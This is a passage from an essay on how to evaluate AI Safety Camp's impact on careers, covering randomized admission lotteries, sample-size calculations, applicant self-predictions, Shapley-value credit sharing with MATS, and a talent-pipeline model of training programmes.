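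Somebody who works with the training programme ML4Good raised a more basic objection in reply to Thomas-Walters. The three best participants in a course of 15 often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and this design would never compare those three with anyone. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme, so it may make the most difference to people near the admission cutoff. Both points could be true, so the method is better for deciding whether to take ten more people than for deciding whether a programme should exist. It would suit the camp better than most programmes, because Linda Linsefors's case for a low bar depends on what people near the cutoff gain from the camp.

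### Drawing lots

If a programme assigns places at random, the people who get a place and those who don't should differ only by chance, apart from the effects of the programme itself. Organisations similar to the camp have tried this. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal charities, randomly selected 161 of 321 applicants to be offered an online course and 68 of another 134 to be offered a careers call. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports encouraging differences six months later, such as in the number of relevant career steps people had taken.

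However, many people did not complete the second survey, and more dropped out of the control group than out of the groups that received help, so the people who remained were no longer a random selection. When another organisation, Rethink Priorities, reanalysed the data, the effects were about as large but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked people's jobs on LinkedIn, which does not depend on them completing a survey, and those results looked promising too. But it checked only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which is early for a change of career.

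CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for female junior economists, provides stronger evidence. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) describes how applicants were randomly assigned to a group that could attend or a control group. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) found that the women who attended were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at a leading institution. Ginther and Na (2021) found that they also had three more co-authors and 1.6 more publications before tenure. The extra co-authors did not fully explain the extra publications.

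This is a reason to doubt Arb's assumption that a programme as short as the camp can't affect anyone's productivity for long. The economists already had academic jobs, though, so the same may not be true of people new to a field.

Lotteries can be hard to run. CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, ran a small randomised trial in 2012 but did not include a control group in its next study. CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* explains that a control group would have required finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away. The camp already turns people away, so it would only have to change how it chooses some of its participants.

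Kidd opposed a lottery at MATS because mentors there volunteer their time and want to work only with the best people. Kidd also thought that even slightly weaker selection could do serious harm if advanced AI is only a few years away. In addition, the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Camp leads might object for similar reasons, but they would have less reason to if each first chose the people they definitely wanted and then named a few others they would be equally happy to accept. The organisers could then draw lots among these others for the remaining places.

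### How many people a study would need

Suppose that 10% of borderline applicants would enter the field without the camp and 18% would with it. This rise of eight percentage points is close to Arb's 7.9% conversion rate. An assessor who wants an 80% chance of detecting it, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the camp has no effect, needs this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

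Here p₁ is the share who enter without the camp and p₂ the share who enter with it. Putting in the numbers gives

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.148) / 0.0064 ≈ 291

or about 580 people in total. The answer changes quickly with the size of the effect:

| Enter without the camp | Enter with the camp | People needed in total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 15% | 1,360 |
| 10% | 18% | 580 |
| 10% | 20% | 390 |
| 10% | 35% | 80 |

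Even if the organisers had admitted half of the 405 applications that Ellen reported for AISC10 by lottery, they would have had only about a 65% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 18%. A lottery among 80 borderline applicants for 40 places is more realistic, but it would have about an 18% chance of detecting that rise. Reaching 580 people this way would take seven or eight editions, and the camp would probably have changed a good deal by then.

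Dropouts increase the number of people the study needs. If a quarter of those who win a place leave early and gain nothing, the share of that whole group entering the field falls from 18% to 16%, and the required sample rises to about 980. The assessor has to count dropouts with the group that won places. Leaving them out would favour the camp, because people who stay to the end are probably more committed than average.

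A small lottery could mislead donors who read "no significant effect" as "no effect". Suppose there were 40 winners and 40 losers, and 7 winners and 4 losers entered the field. The difference would be 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of about 22.5, so the camp could be harmful, useless or far better than Arb thought. The result would be worth publishing mainly because researchers could combine it with later ones.

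Thomas-Walters suggests combining data from several programmes, which would give an answer much sooner. But the answer would be an average, and the camp differs from the other programmes in its cost, format and admissions. Some programmes have effects large enough to show up clearly. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) randomly offered some high-achieving African candidates mentoring and help with the cost of applying to graduate schools. Enrolment in Europe or North America among those offered help was nearly double the control group's 16%. Those candidates faced specific obstacles that the programme could remove. The camp could have an effect of that size if the main obstacle keeping its applicants out of AI safety is the lack of a first project.

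### Asking for predictions in advance

The camp could also ask every applicant what they expect to be doing in 18 months if they don't get in, and how likely they think they are to be working on AI safety. This would take almost no effort, and the organisers could start with the next edition. It would improve on BlueDot's approach because it would help distinguish people who are "interested in AI safety" but have a 10% chance of entering the field from those who have an 80% chance.

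Suppose 150 participants estimate, on average, that they would have a 20% chance of entering the field without the camp. At that rate, about 30 would enter without it. If 42 do enter, the camp seems to have added 12. But people often misjudge their own prospects, and comparing rejected applicants' estimates with their actual careers would show by how much. If they also estimated 20% but only 12% entered the field, a better forecast for the participants is 18, and the camp's estimated contribution rises to 24. This correction works only if both groups misjudge their chances to a similar degree.

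Applicants may exaggerate their chances to impress a lead, so the organisers should not show leads the answers until the teams are complete. Honest predictions would also let a lottery study use fewer people, because the assessor could adjust for differences that existed before the draw. If the predictions explained a quarter of the variation in who enters the field, the study would need about 440 people instead of 580.

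None of these methods shows whether an alumnus took a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. If so, the camp helped the alumnus but did not add a researcher to the field. Thomas-Walters proposes asking employers, when they hire someone, who else they considered and what they would have done without the person they chose. Nobody appears to have asked this about the camp's alumni.

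### Sharing the credit between programmes

Many people attend more than one programme. In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and nine had moved directly between MATS and the camp. The real number is probably higher, because people are less likely to list less selective programmes on LinkedIn.

Adding up the programmes' results can therefore count one success twice, as with Apollo Research. The camp lists Apollo's co-founders among its alumni, and Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo would not exist without that programme.

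This invented example shows how the credit could be divided. Someone has a 30% chance of entering the field with neither programme, 50% with the camp alone, 60% with MATS alone and 90% with both, so the two programmes together add 60 percentage points. Removing the camp would lower the chance from 90% to 60%, a loss of 30 points, and removing MATS would lower it to 50%, a loss of 40. These losses total 70 points, 10 more than the programmes' combined effect.

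The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the programmes could be added. The camp adds 20 points if it comes first (from 30% to 50%) and 30 if it comes after MATS (from 60% to 90%). The same calculation for MATS gives 30 and 40:

camp = (20 + 30) / 2 = 25

MATS = (30 + 40) / 2 = 35

| Way of counting | Camp | MATS | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What each adds on its own | 20 | 30 | 50 |
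| What would be lost without each | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 35 | 60 |

Which number to use depends on the decision. If MATS will continue whatever happens, a donor deciding whether to save the camp should use 30, because that is what would be lost for this person if the camp closed. But donors can go wrong if they all reason this way. Suppose the camp costs the equivalent of 28 points and MATS the equivalent of 38. Each looks worth funding if the other exists, since the camp adds 30 and MATS adds 40. Together, though, they cost 66 and produce 60, so it would be better to fund neither. Donors could spot this problem from the Shapley values of 25 and 35, because each is lower than the programme's cost.

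The Shapley value only divides up an effect that someone has already estimated, which here requires estimating four probabilities. An alumni survey can help estimate the 90%, but is little help with the other three. Assigning places in both programmes by lottery could in principle provide estimates of all four, but in this example it would take about 2,500 people to show reliably that the camp adds more for someone who also attends MATS.

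### Judging each programme by its stage

Kidd proposed a way around the problem in the discussion under Holton and Yagudin's assessment. Kidd sees AI safety training as a pipeline in which people first learn that the AI safety problem exists, then come to understand it ("informed talent"), and then become able to develop solutions and attract a job or funding ("empowered talent"). Kidd would judge each programme by how well it moves people through its own stage. For both the camp and MATS, that means turning informed people into empowered ones, taking into account cost, time saved and demands on mentors. Funders would then give the most to whichever stage was holding up the later ones, provided that more money would help.

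Linsefors rejected the whole model. She said she couldn't place the camp in the pipeline because its participants are at every point in their careers, and that this mixture helps the projects. One person who led a project one year joined somebody else's team in the next edition. Linsefors saw this as an experienced person lending their expertise, though in Kidd's diagram it looks like a step backwards. She also thought the diagram made the camp and MATS look interchangeable, or like better and worse versions of the same thing. She had no alternative model, and suspected that any equally tidy one would be just as bad.

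Some evidence supports each view. Among the MATS alumni in Clay's data, 15.1% had done another fellowship beforehand and only 6.9% did one afterwards, as Kidd's model would predict for a programme near the end of the pipeline. But across all nine fellowships the figures were almost equal, at 12.4% before and 11.1% after. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was working on a project at AI Safety Camp after going through MATS.

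A study using Kidd's proposal would still need a comparison group, because some informed people become empowered within a year without any programme, but it could be much smaller. Suppose 30% of borderline applicants would be ready for a job or a grant a year later without the camp, and 50% with it. A lottery could detect that difference with about 180 people, or two to three editions with 80 borderline applicants each. The organisers would need to define "ready" before they saw any results, and someone would have to check later how many of these people went on to work in AI safety.
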